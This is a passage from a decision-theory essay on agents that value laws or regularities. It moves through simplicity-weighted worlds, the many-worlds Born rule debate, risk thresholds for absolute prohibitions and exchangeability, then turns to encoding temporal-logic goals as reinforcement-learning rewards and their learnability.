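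Gliders are easy to count in a universe that is a Game of Life, but not in one that may have entirely different physics. Kosoy chooses a way to read any sequence as a history of the grid, whether or not the history follows the rules. The agent prefers histories in which many cells obey the rules of the Game of Life and many of those cells contain gliders, so a glider counts only where the rules hold. The agent resembles a law-valuer on the summary view of laws, because it wants events to follow a certain pattern as well as include certain results.

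Reading the sequences differently changes the expected utilities only by a limited factor. The lengths of programs also depend on the programming language, but Kosoy mentions a view, which she attributes to Garrabrant, that this does not matter either because only the product of weight and utility means anything. Suppose that in another language R takes 10 bits and E takes 13. The ratio of the weights on E and R changes from 8:1 to 1:8, but the agent will make the same choices as before if it also values everything under E 64 times as much relative to R. Kosoy adds, however, that a computable utility function cannot completely cancel the advantage that Solomonoff's weights give to places that are easy to describe.

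Dai doubts that easily described places deserve an advantage. In a universe that lasts forever, he sees no reason to care much more about a remote moment with a short description than about other moments equally far in the future. Kosoy suggests that more processes in other universes simulate the easily described parts, so more copies of them exist. This explains the advantage only if reality is something like a machine running every program. Dai asks how we could know that, or know which machine it is.

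*PSA*, a 2026 forum post, proposes adding up everything of value in all possible worlds without weights, using numbers for which infinity plus one is greater than infinity. But the total can depend on the order of addition. The post suggests that the only principled order may be one given by some universal computer, which would bring back a kind of simplicity prior.

An agent's concern for other worlds can also interfere with its decisions in its own world. Suppose an updateless pharmacist starts out giving probability 1/2 each to fairness and need mattering most. She then learns that need matters most, and that Ann needs today's dose more than Bo does. Serving Ann is worth 1 by the values she would have if need mattered most. Tossing a coin is worth 3 by the values she would have if fairness mattered most, which also apply to this case. Weighted by her prior probabilities, a toss is worth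 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and serving Ann is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so her policy is to toss the coin even though she knows that need matters most.

Forum writers call such preferences "nosy". One way to restrain them is to limit each set of values to a fixed total of concern, say 1. If 0.25 of the concern in the fairness values goes to cases where need matters, only 0.75 is left for cases where fairness does. A toss is then worth 0.125, and Ann gets the dose. Concern then works much like probability, since giving more to one world leaves less for the others. Law-valuers are especially likely to need this limit, because anyone who wants E to hold in every possible world has nosy preferences.

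### When every result happens

Quantum mechanics offers a case where the weights come from physics. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of the world. The wave function, which is the complete physical state of all the branches, gives each branch a weight. These weights serve as probabilities under the Born rule. But if an agent knows that all the results will occur, it is hard to see what could have a probability of 2/3.

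David Deutsch argued in 1999 that any rational agent who knew the weights would act as if they were probabilities. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, turned this into a rigorous theorem. Besides assuming that agents can rank their options and have enough options available, he relies mainly on four axioms:

- **Diachronic consistency:** if an agent's successors on every branch would prefer one follow-up act to another, so does the agent now.
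- **Branching indifference:** an agent does not mind extra branching that leaves everyone's rewards the same.
- **State supervenience:** an agent's preferences depend only on the physical state in which the acts leave its branch.
- **Continuity:** very small changes to two acts do not reverse a preference between them.

Suppose a measurement has two results of equal weight, and an agent can choose which of them will bring a reward. Each successor can then erase the record of the result without changing anyone's reward. Whichever result the agent chose, the final state is the same, with a reward on one branch and no reward on another of equal weight. By the first three axioms, the agent must be indifferent about which result brings the reward.

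Now suppose the reward comes on a branch of weight 2/3. The successor on that branch would not mind making another measurement that splits it into two branches of weight 1/3, each with the same reward. So a reward on a branch of weight 2/3 is worth as much as the same reward on each of two branches of weight 1/3, and the agent has to treat weights like probabilities. The argument requires continuity only to exclude infinite differences in value and to cover acts with infinitely many possible rewards.

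The obvious alternative, counting every branch equally, makes a gamble's value depend on later measurements. A reward *r* on one of two branches is worth *r*/2. But if the successor with the reward makes another two-way measurement, two of the three branches have the reward, and the same gamble is worth 2*r*/3. Wallace also points out that real quantum mechanics has no definite number of branches to count.

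Hilary Greaves interprets the weights as a "caring measure", which specifies how much a rational agent should care about each branch. Like Garrabrant, she treats weights as degrees of concern. However, physics determines her weights, whereas a simplicity weighting depends on the choice of language. If Wallace's axioms are requirements of rationality, an agent who cared about branches in other proportions would be making a mistake.

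### Caring about the whole wave function

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, denies that rationality requires an agent to maximise the weighted sum of the rewards on its branches. If Everett was right, the wave function with all its branches is real, and an agent can have preferences about it as a whole. The weighted sum gives one way to rank wave functions, and an agent who ranked them differently would be irrational to maximise it.

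In Price's main example, a shark has bitten off his right leg, and surgeons offer to replace it with a reversed copy of his left. On the way to the clinic, he learns that they will copy his whole body and take the copy's only leg, so the copy will wake up in another ward with no legs. This troubles him much more than a small risk of losing a leg himself. It would trouble him just as much if the other ward were on a branch of very low weight. We usually ignore an unlikely misfortune because we are confident that nobody will suffer it, but on Everett's view someone will suffer it.

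Price thinks choices about branches are more like choices about how to treat a group of people. A parent might rather leave $1,000 to each of seven children than leave $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh, even though nobody does worse under the unequal will. Greaves replies that the people on the branches, unlike the children, are all future versions of the agent. Price answers that decision theory deals with what the agent cares about when choosing, whether or not that concerns the agent's own future.

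Wallace replies that much of what Price wants is compatible with the Born rule. If an agent assigns a terrible result a utility of minus one million, it will accept that result in exchange for a gain of 1 only if the branches where the result occurs have a total weight of less than about one in a million. An agent that would refuse however small the weight violates continuity, and Wallace argues that no physical agent could distinguish between options that finely. He adds that infinite disutilities cause the same problem in ordinary decision theory.

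This deals with the fear of terrible results but not with the preference for equality. Suppose an agent can have $1,000 on each of two equal branches, or $1,100 on one and $1,000 on the other. Wallace's axioms require the agent to take the second option if more money is better on any branch. Price's agent might prefer the first. If its richer successor stopped caring about the other branch and was glad of the extra $100, the agent would violate diachronic consistency. Wallace defends that axiom well. Branching happens trillions of times a second, so an agent that kept violating it would be in constant conflict with its successors and could hardly act at all.

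But the richer successor might still care about equality and wish that the $100 had never arrived, in which case there would be no conflict. This agent violates only state supervenience, because its successors care about more than the state of their own branch. Wallace defends that axiom by arguing that it is irrational to value the same physical state differently under different descriptions. Price's agent doesn't do this, since it always gives the same wave function the same value. Wallace's theorem therefore seems to hold for agents who care only about their own branch, but he has not shown that rationality requires everyone to do so.

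The preference for E over R raises the same issue if the pharmacist's coin toss is a quantum measurement. Under E, Ann then gets today's dose on one branch and Bo gets it on the other, while under R Ann gets it on both. If the patients' needs are equal, the Born rule makes E and R equally good. Wallace discusses a similar example, suggested by Adam Elga, in which a student likes physics more than history but would most like to study physics on half the branches and history on the rest. He replies that either the student on a history branch will want to switch, which violates diachronic consistency, or "history after that process" is a different reward from plain history. A law-valuer could accept the second description, just as she could count "a dose under E" as an outcome. She could also say she cares about both branches, which is simpler if both exist.

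*Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) notes that physicists and philosophers still disagree about what the theorem achieves. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) argues that no principle about rational agents can give us a reason to treat the weights as probabilities. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) avoids the dispute by adopting the Born rule as an axiom. That may be enough for physics, but it leaves open whether an agent may care about the wave function in some other way.

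Price considers whether someone in a single world could similarly care about chances themselves, as Stefánsson and Bradley think people do. He doubts it, because other branches contain people and legs, which everyone cares about, while chances are something "only a metaphysician could love". Bo's complaint that he never had a chance of getting the medicine suggests otherwise, since he can make it without having any views about metaphysics.

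Price's explanation of why we ignore unlikely misfortunes also suggests a way to tell the two pharmacists apart. Suppose they both learn that the 10-bit and 13-bit worlds are equally real. The believer gave R less weight only because she doubted its world existed. If she now counts every dose equally, the contract gains one dose and loses five, so she refuses to sign. The carer always thought both worlds were real, so she still signs.

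Garrabrant would probably reject this test, since he does not think there is any fact about existence to learn. But Kokotajlo asked him a similar question about what he would do if someone proved that an objective measure over worlds existed and favoured simple ones. Garrabrant replied that he would adopt that measure in place of his own weights and would not count simplicity twice. His weights would then change in response to a discovery about the world, as beliefs do. A law-valuer's preference for E need not change, because she can still want E to hold however little weight an objective measure gives it.

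## How does valuing a law change choice under risk and uncertainty?

Some law-valuers want a law that has no exceptions anywhere. Suppose the pharmacist wants it to be true that nobody ever hands over a dose without a fair toss. A single violation in any dispensary would make this law permanently false, and since people make mistakes, one may well occur. How much this risk affects her choices depends on whether she wants the law unbroken or only wants people to comply as often as possible.

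### One breach in a thousand

Suppose each dose carries a 0.001 probability of a breach, independently of the others. The probability that the law holds for all *n* doses is then 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.37 for 1,000 doses and 0.007 for 5,000. Someone who values the share of doses that follow a toss expects a share of 0.999 in both cases.

These two agents also have different reasons to comply. The table shows how much the pharmacist expects to lose if she deliberately skips the toss for the second dose, in a history of 1,000 doses where full compliance is worth 1. Its last row adds a law that tolerates some exceptions.

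| What she values | Loss if the first dose followed a toss | Loss if the first dose was a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No breach at all | 0.37 | 0 |
| The share of doses that follow a toss | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| At least 99 per cent of doses following a toss | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 |

If she values only the unbroken law, a single breach makes all further tosses worthless to her, and she would skip them to save a minute. If she values the share, every toss is worth the same whatever has happened before. If she values the tolerant law, she has hardly any reason to toss, because that law is almost certain to hold and skipping one toss would break it only if exactly ten of the other doses were breaches.

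Over 5,000 doses, the amount a strict law-valuer loses through a breach depends on when it happens. She loses only 0.007 by skipping the first toss, because someone will probably break the law anyway, so a bribe worth 0.01 would persuade her to skip it. If the law has survived 4,000 doses, she loses 0.37 by skipping the next toss, and if it survives until the last toss, she loses almost 1 by skipping that one. Someone who values the share loses 0.0002 by skipping any toss.

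These figures assume she knows that nobody has broken the law yet. If her credence in that is 0.01, her losses are a hundred times smaller. For a law about every dispensary in history, her credence should presumably be close to zero, and she will act much as if she had already seen a breach. She could instead care about a law that starts today, but if she is willing to restart the law after every breach, she will lose little from any breach.

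She also cares whether risks are correlated. Suppose 1,000 dispensaries can either each use their own tossing machine, which fails with probability 0.001, or all share one machine, which fails for everyone at once with the same probability. The strict law holds all day with probability 0.37 with separate machines and 0.999 with a shared one, so she wants them to share. Someone who values the share of proper tosses is indifferent, because her utility is separable and the expected share is 0.999 either way. Someone who wants at least 99 per cent compliance prefers separate machines, which are almost certain to achieve it.

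### When an act may break the law

A pharmacist usually knows whether she has tossed a coin, but it is often unclear whether an act complies with a law. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) raised this problem for absolute prohibitions, which rule out an act however much good it would do. Such prohibitions usually restrict the agent's own acts, so they fit an agent who follows rules, but anyone who ranks an unbroken law above every other good has a similar problem.

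The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case in which two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Under your moral theory, you should shoot a skier who means to kill, but must never shoot one who does not know what he is doing. You think each skier has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other.

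Suppose the prohibition applies only when the probability of killing an innocent person is above 10 per cent. Each skier has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent, so you may shoot either one. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92² = 0.1536, so you may not shoot both. Judging each shot on its own would avoid this conflict. But a single bullet that hit both skiers would carry the full 15 per cent risk, so you would be allowed to shoot them with two bullets but not with one, which seems absurd.

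Without a risk threshold, a prohibition on killing covers too much or too little. If it forbids any act that might kill someone, you may not drive a friend to the airport, because you might kill a pedestrian. If it forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it hardly ever applies.

One could limit the total risk of a series of acts. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that this would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose a court convicts people only when their probability of innocence is one in 10,000, a thousandth of the 10 per cent threshold. After 1,054 such convictions, the probability that it has punished an innocent person is above 10 per cent, so it has to stop convicting people. Setting a separate limit for each jury is no better. One jury might then need to be only 95 per cent sure of guilt, while another had to be 99 per cent sure because it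 had taken a risk in an earlier trial.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch proposed limiting the risk to each person instead. Neither skier has more than an 8 per cent chance of being wrongly killed, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. Huemer replied with the case of a soldier who can end a war by shooting a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. The soldier can also end it by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. No civilian in those cities faces more than a 10 per cent risk, so under a 10 per cent limit per person he should destroy a city rather than shoot the man.

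Another complaint about thresholds is that any number seems arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney gives a reason for choosing one. A man has tickets for a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Keeping a promise is better than anything else he could do, and breaking one is worse than anything else. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. When the probability that he promised is at least 0.5, painting stochastically dominates the game, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. It is then hard to see how choosing the game could be rational. Below 0.5, the game is more likely to give him at least 20, so dominance does not rule out choosing it.

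A threshold of 0.5 is worryingly lenient for killing, but Tarsney presents it as a minimum that other principles could make stricter. In *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019), dominance by itself also places stronger limits on agents who are very unsure how much value the world contains independently of their current choice.

Tarsney resolves the skiers case by judging each choice separately. Someone who could shoot the skiers one at a time makes two choices, even if he uses a single bullet. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he makes one choice, and its 15 per cent risk is above the threshold. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive but thinks an absolutist has no better option. Otherwise, small steps lead from permitting one risk of 0.01 to permitting a thousand of them, which will kill at least one innocent person with probability 0.99996. Further steps lead to permitting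 someone to press a button that is certain to kill ten innocent people and save 10,000.

A law-valuer cannot judge the two shots separately, because whether the law stays unbroken depends on both. She does not need to if the law has finite value for her. Suppose an unbroken law is worth 1 and saving each group of ten is worth 0.1. One shot then gains her 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02, and shooting both gains her 0.2 − 0.1536 = 0.0464, so her verdicts do not conflict. Huemer recommends finite weights for the same reason. But the prohibition is then no longer absolute, because with these values, saving more than a hundred people would justify an act that is certain to break the law.

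### A decision theory for deontologists

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar develops this approach for deontologists, who think an act can be wrong even if it would have the best results. An agent considers how strongly her reasons support an act in each possible state of the world, and weights that strength by the state's probability. Her reasons can include a special reason not to kill anyone herself, so the theory need not require her to commit one murder to prevent two.

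Lazar argues against ignoring improbable states, because their probabilities depend on how finely we divide them. If a firefighter may ignore anything with a probability below 0.01, he can divide a dangerous change in the weather into combinations of wind and temperature so exact that he may ignore every one. Lazar also points out that we could reach any verdict that comes from treating probabilities in an unusual way by adjusting the values instead. For instance, he thinks a soldier who kills an innocent person acts worse the more likely it was that the victim was innocent, because taking a greater risk shows more disrespect, and this disrespect can be counted in the value of the act. Like a law-valuer, the soldier has reason to care about an earlier probability even after he knows the result, although here the probability comes from his beliefs or evidence.

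Lazar's rule permits an agent to choose a worse act if every better act would either require too great a sacrifice from the agent or be better only because it benefits the agent. For example, you may keep your ticket to a play even if someone else would enjoy it slightly more. A pharmacist could refuse to protect a law if protecting it would require a great sacrifice from her. Lazar leaves open how to judge a series of risky choices, which may look acceptable one at a time but not together.

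Absolutists can keep more of their view if they cap the value of the good a breach can do. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolutism using orthodox expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which killing an innocent person is worth −1,000 and saving lives can never be worth more than 100. No number of lives then justifies a certain killing, but enough of them can justify a risk of almost 10 per cent. Suppose shooting a skier saves ten people but carries an 8 per cent risk of killing an innocent person, and that saving ten people is worth 90 and saving twenty is worth 99. Shooting one skier is worth 90 − 80 = 10, but shooting two is worth 99 − 160 = −61, so you should shoot only one.

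This advice is consistent, but the second group might reasonably ask why their lives are worth only 9. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, defends such limits by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on whether the act also wrongs someone. A law-valuer who thinks a dose is worth four times as much under Law E makes a similar claim. But that does not obviously explain why saving one group should make saving another so much less valuable.

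Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, avoids this problem by putting lives and lesser goods on separate scales. Lesser goods count only when the options are equal with respect to lives. Taken strictly, this would forbid driving to a pharmacy to cure a friend's headache if there were a one in ten million risk of a fatal accident. Smith therefore lets agents ignore very small risks, but this is open to Lazar's objection about dividing up states. Suppose one pill in ten million is poisoned and the others cure headaches. The chance of handing over the poisoned pill seems small enough to ignore, but the chance of handing over any other particular pill is just as small, and an agent cannot ignore every possibility.

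Smith argues that an agent may ignore an outcome because it would be abnormal, not because it is improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive would be abnormal, whereas picking the poisoned pill is arguably no more abnormal than picking any other. This explains why two equally probable risks seem different, but it requires a way to measure abnormality as well as probability.

### Laws as parameters

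The pharmacist may also be unsure which law is in force. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed how this uncertainty can come from judging that the days are alike. Someone's beliefs are exchangeable if reordering the days doesn't change the probabilities, so that Ann getting the dose on Monday and Bo on Tuesday is as probable as the reverse. De Finetti proved that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of days can be described as believing that Ann has the same chance of getting the dose every day, but being unsure what that chance is.

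Suppose the pharmacist thinks Ann's daily chance of getting the dose is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. The probability that Ann gets the first two doses is then (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, and it is the same for Bo. The two mixed sequences each have a probability of 0.16, so the order does not matter. The pharmacist can still learn from results. If Ann gets Monday's dose, the probability that she gets Tuesday's rises from 0.5 to 0.68.

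Statisticians call the unknown chance a parameter. It works like a law because it stays the same from day to day and determines how probable each result is. But some laws are not parameters of this kind. If the pharmacist has any positive credence that the patients will strictly alternate forever, the order of the days matters to her, so her beliefs are not exchangeable.

*A Subjective Foundation of Objective Probability* (De Castro and Al-Najjar, 2009) extends de Finetti's idea from beliefs to preferences. The agent's preferences must be transitive and continuous, and she must regard one bet as at least as good as another if it pays at least as much whatever happens. She must also treat the days as interchangeable, meaning that she values a bet on Monday's dose the same as an equal share in similar bets on many days. She does not have to maximise expected utility, or even be able to compare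 every pair of options.

So this agent values a bet that pays 1 if Ann gets Monday's dose exactly as much as a payment equal to Ann's long-run share of the doses. To compare any two bets, the agent needs to know only what each would pay on average under each parameter.

De Castro and Al-Najjar regard probabilities as constructions in the agent's mind, so their parameters are not governing laws. But because each parameter corresponds to a long-run frequency, the agent can prefer a world in which each patient gets half the doses. This resembles valuing a law on Lewis's view, except that no finite run of results can change a long-run frequency. The agent can therefore hope for equal shares even after Ann gets the first twenty doses.

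### A known chance and an unknown one

According to De Castro and Al-Najjar, rival decision theories can agree about the parameters and differ only in how they treat uncertainty about them. Suppose Bo can register for one day at either of two dispensaries, and getting the dose is worth 1 to him. Law E holds at the first, so his chance of getting the dose there is 1/2. At the second, the same patient gets the dose every day, but Bo does not know whether he is that patient, so his chance is either 0 or 1.

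If Bo has a credence of 1/2 in each possibility, expected utility theory values both dispensaries at 0.5. But he may have no definite credence and may, for example, consider every credence from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci 2011) surveys theories for agents whose beliefs do not fit a single probability function. On one well-known theory, Bo should value each option by its lowest expected utility across the credences he considers reasonable, so the second dispensary is worth only 0.3. On another, he prefers an option only if all of those credences support it, so he cannot rank the two dispensaries.

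The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, gives Bo definite credences but treats them differently from ordinary chances. He works out his expected utility under each possible law, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages these numbers using his credences in the laws:

V = Σ μ(law) × φ(expected utility under that law)

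Here μ is Bo's credence in each law. If φ is the square root, the first dispensary scores √0.5 = 0.71. The second scores 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √1 = 0.5, so Bo prefers the first. A known chance of 1/4 would also score 0.5, so he would accept a known chance half as large as the first dispensary's to avoid the uncertainty at the second.

Bo's preference is an example of ambiguity aversion. Klibanoff and colleagues separate the ambiguity, which is a feature of Bo's beliefs, from his attitude to it, which the shape of φ represents. If φ were a straight line, he would be indifferent between the dispensaries.

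Bo's apparent preference for one law over another arises only because he does not know which law he would get if he did not choose E. If he learns that he is the favoured patient at the second dispensary, its score rises to 1 and he goes there. De Castro and Al-Najjar prove more generally that an agent with exchangeable preferences who thinks there is nothing to learn about the parameter must maximise expected utility. Ambiguity aversion then has no effect, whereas someone who values equal chances still prefers E when she knows exactly which law holds.

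The difference is even clearer for an official who thinks Ann and Bo need the dose equally. One patient gets a dose under any of these laws, so her expected utility is always 1 and both dispensaries score √1 = 1. The smooth model therefore gives the official no reason to prefer E, whatever the shape of φ. Buchak's risk function failed to explain a preference for E over R for much the same reason.

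Even so, Bo's scores could represent a desire about chances. If chances have diminishing value, as Bradley suggests, a 50% chance might itself be worth 0.71 to Bo, and some of that value would remain even if he lost.

We cannot tell from Bo's choice of dispensary whether he values the chance or only dislikes ignorance. We would learn more by asking him after he has lost, when he knows which law was in force. If having had a 50% chance consoles him somewhat, he cares about more than his earlier ignorance.

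## What happens when a machine is given a regularity as its goal?

Suppose a machine replaces the pharmacist, and its designer wants it to toss a coin before every dose. The usual way to train such a machine is reinforcement learning, in which it tries acts, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns a policy that earns a high total. The designer therefore has to express the regularity as numerical rewards.

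### From a formula to a reward

Computer scientists often write regularities in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs. Its formulas are true or false of an infinite sequence of states. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, illustrate the two main operators with standard training problems. "Always *p*" fits the goal of keeping a pole upright, and "eventually *p*" fits the goal of getting a car to the top of a hill. "Always eventually *p*" means that *p* happens infinitely often, because at every moment *p* still has to happen again. A machine with one of these goals tries to maximise the probability that the formula is true.

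The truth of a temporal-logic formula depends only on the history. If Ann gets every dose by luck under E, the same formulas about doses are true as if she gets them under R. A machine with such a formula as its goal therefore values a pattern of events, which amounts to valuing a law only if Lewis's view of laws is correct.

The designer can score "always toss before a dose" with an automaton, a simple device that moves between a few states as events occur. This one starts in the state "intact" and moves permanently to a second state, "broken", at the first dose without a toss. The machine could receive a reward of 1 for each day the automaton ends in "intact".

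Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, run an automaton alongside the environment and treat the two as one larger environment. The automaton's state carries whatever the machine needs to know about the past, so the reward depends only on the current state of this larger environment. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that the best policy for a history-dependent reward needs no memory beyond the automaton's state.

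But a reward for each intact day does not quite match the goal. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, for example by a factor of 0.9 per day. Suppose one policy has a 0.5 chance of never breaking the rule and otherwise breaks it on the first day. Never breaking the rule earns a discounted total of 10, so this policy's expected total is 0.5 × 10 = 5. A second policy always breaks the rule on day 100 and earns about 9.9997. The machine will choose the second policy, even though that policy has no chance of making "always toss" true. A discount factor above 0.993 would reverse this choice, but if the second policy broke the rule on day 10,000 instead, the factor would have to be even closer to 1.

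Discounted rewards can't solve this problem in general. Rajeev Alur and colleagues proved that no translation of "eventually *p*" into discounted rewards preserves the best policies in every environment. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) explain this result in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. Average reward over an unlimited future works better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives a translation into average rewards that preserves the best policies without using the environment's probabilities.

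The designer still has to be careful about what to count. For the goal "infinitely often *p*", an automaton can give a signal each time *p* occurs, but the signals only have to continue forever, however far apart they are. Hahn and colleagues point out that a policy guaranteed to produce a signal every ten steps is better than one with a 0.5 chance of never producing any, even if the second policy otherwise produces one at every step.

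### What the current state leaves out

Without an automaton, rewards can express much less. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the current state, the act and the next state. They found that no such reward can pick out certain sets of acceptable policies, or certain rankings of policies or of histories. One example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no such reward makes all four better than every policy that mixes directions.

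A dispensary with a morning and an afternoon clinic shows why. Suppose the machine must serve Ann at one clinic and Bo at the other, in either order. If both orders earn the highest possible total, then serving either patient must be a best choice at each clinic. So serving Ann twice must also earn the highest total. For the same reason, a utility function separable over events could not represent a wish for an even split. Adding an automaton that records who got the morning dose solves the problem.

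Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three acts. In nearly every setting, rewards could express some of the tasks but not all, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The results assume a finite environment and policies that do not randomise. They also exclude rewards that depend on history, so they mainly show that a designer who wants a regularity has to give the machine some memory.

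Memory of events is not always enough to reward a goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which rewards that depend only on the current state can express three further classes of task, including modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. A preference for E over R when the doses are the same is modal in this sense. An automaton that tracks only doses cannot reward E more than R in that case, however many states it has.

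### What a machine can learn from finite data

Even a well-chosen formula may be hard to learn. Yang and colleagues ask for a standard guarantee, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The designer chooses a margin of error and a probability of failure. The machine must find a policy within that margin of the best one, with at most that probability of failing. The number of trials allowed must not depend on the environment's unknown probabilities.

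Yang and colleagues prove that this is possible only for formulas that a fixed number of steps can settle. A machine can learn "toss before each of the first 1,000 doses" in this sense, but not "toss before every dose". Their proof uses pairs of environments that are hard to tell apart. Suppose a machine must eventually install E. It has two unlabelled switches, one of which installs E permanently and the other R. Each press works with probability *p* and otherwise does nothing. The best policy is to keep pressing the right switch, which is certain to work eventually. But if no press has worked during training, the machine can only guess which switch is right.

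The probability that *N* presses all do nothing is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To keep the probability of failure below δ, the machine therefore needs at least

*N* = log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)

presses. For δ = 0.1, this is 16 presses if *p* is 0.1 and 1,609 if *p* is 0.001. Since *p* could be smaller still, no number chosen in advance is enough. The goal of never installing R has the same problem. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on an environment like this one, the number of samples needed for a 0.9 chance of success rose steeply as *p* fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

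The theorem rules out a single guarantee that covers every possible environment, but machines may still learn such goals in practice. Much of the later work adds an assumption. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) obtains the guarantee if the designer knows roughly how long a policy's finite behaviour takes to match its infinite behaviour. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives nearly optimal sample sizes for recurrence goals with constraints, but assumes a simulator that can sample the result of any act in any state.

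Palasamudram and colleagues instead use a guess that shrinks at each stage. At stage *k*, their algorithm assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and it runs enough simulations to get within 1/2ᵏ of the best policy with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. In the switch example with *p* = 0.001, the assumption becomes true at stage 10. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on the algorithm produces only optimal policies. But that stage depends on facts about the environment that the algorithm is not given, so the designer cannot tell when training has gone on long enough.

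*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses formulas about finite episodes rather than infinite sequences. It rewards several agents at the end of each episode, then estimates from new runs how likely each agent is to satisfy its formula. This kind of assurance seems more useful for a real dispensary, which will operate for a finite time.

### When acting later is always better

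A goal is continuous if, for any margin of error, some finite initial stretch of the history is long enough to determine its value to within that margin. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that every continuous goal has the PAC guarantee. Discounted rewards are continuous because distant days hardly affect the total, and they remain continuous when an automaton supplies the rewards.

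Continuity also matters for a machine that already knows everything about its environment. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The original AIXI maximises rewards, but Wyeth and Hutter allow any continuous utility function over histories and prove that the agent then has an optimal policy.

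In their example of what can go wrong without continuity, an agent can take a certain act on any day but is rewarded only the first time. The reward on day *t* is 1 − 1/*t*, so acting on day 10 is worth 0.9 and acting on day 100 is worth 0.99, but never acting is worth nothing. Whatever day the agent picks, the next day would be better, so it has no optimal policy. The utility function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent never acts. A history in which the agent first acts on a very late day is identical until that day, but is worth almost 1 more.

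Goals about long-run frequency are discontinuous everywhere. Whatever happens in the first *n* days, the two patients could then alternate forever, making Ann's long-run share 1/2, or Ann could get every later dose, making it 1. If these two shares have different values under the goal, the first *n* days never settle the goal's value, however large *n* is. So nothing the machine does in any finite period affects whether it achieves the goal.

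| Goal | Can a finite stretch achieve it? | Can a finite stretch ruin it? |
|---|---|---|
| Toss before each of the first 1,000 doses | Yes | Yes |
| Always toss | No | Yes |
| Toss at least once | Yes | No |
| Toss infinitely often | No | No |
| Toss before all doses in the long run, apart from a vanishing share | No | No |

Only the first goal is continuous. But a machine that values "always toss" has no reason to postpone, because skipping today's toss would make the goal impossible to achieve. With either of the last two goals, the machine can skip today's toss and still achieve the goal. The same will be true tomorrow, but if it skips every day, it fails.

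Tossing every day is still an optimal policy as long as skipping brings no benefit, but even a small benefit can change this. In an example from *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023), an agent chooses the letter *a* or *b* at every step. Its first priority is to choose *b* infinitely often, and its second is to earn a discounted reward of 1 for each *a*. It can get as close as it likes to the total it would earn by always choosing *a*, but it can't reach that total without abandoning its first priority.

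For the dispensary machine, let *b* be a toss and *a* a skipped toss that saves a little time. With a discount factor of 0.9, skipping for ever would earn 10. Tossing every hundredth day earns about 9.99997, and tossing every thousandth day would earn even more. The same happens with the last goal in the table. Skipping for 10 days and then tossing every day earns 6.5, while skipping for 50 days before starting earns 9.95. The long-run share of proper tosses is 100 per cent in both cases, so the machine always does better by starting later.

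One advantage of this indifference to finite stretches is that mistakes during training cannot ruin the goal. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for goals that no finite stretch can violate. The machine learns in one continuous run, whereas most earlier methods repeatedly reset the environment. The method's guarantee applies to environments in which, roughly, the machine can always get back to wherever it needs to be. An environment with the switch for R does not meet this condition, because a machine that pressed the switch could never undo the mistake.

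A designer can prevent postponement by discounting, but a discounted count of proper tosses is separable over events, like the dose-counter's utility. A rule for the first 1,000 doses seems better. It is continuous and learnable, and its value still depends on the whole pattern because a single breach breaks it.

### When the theory changes

So far, we have assumed that the machine's description of the world stays the same. But a machine that learns may replace that description, and the new one may not include the thing the machine valued.

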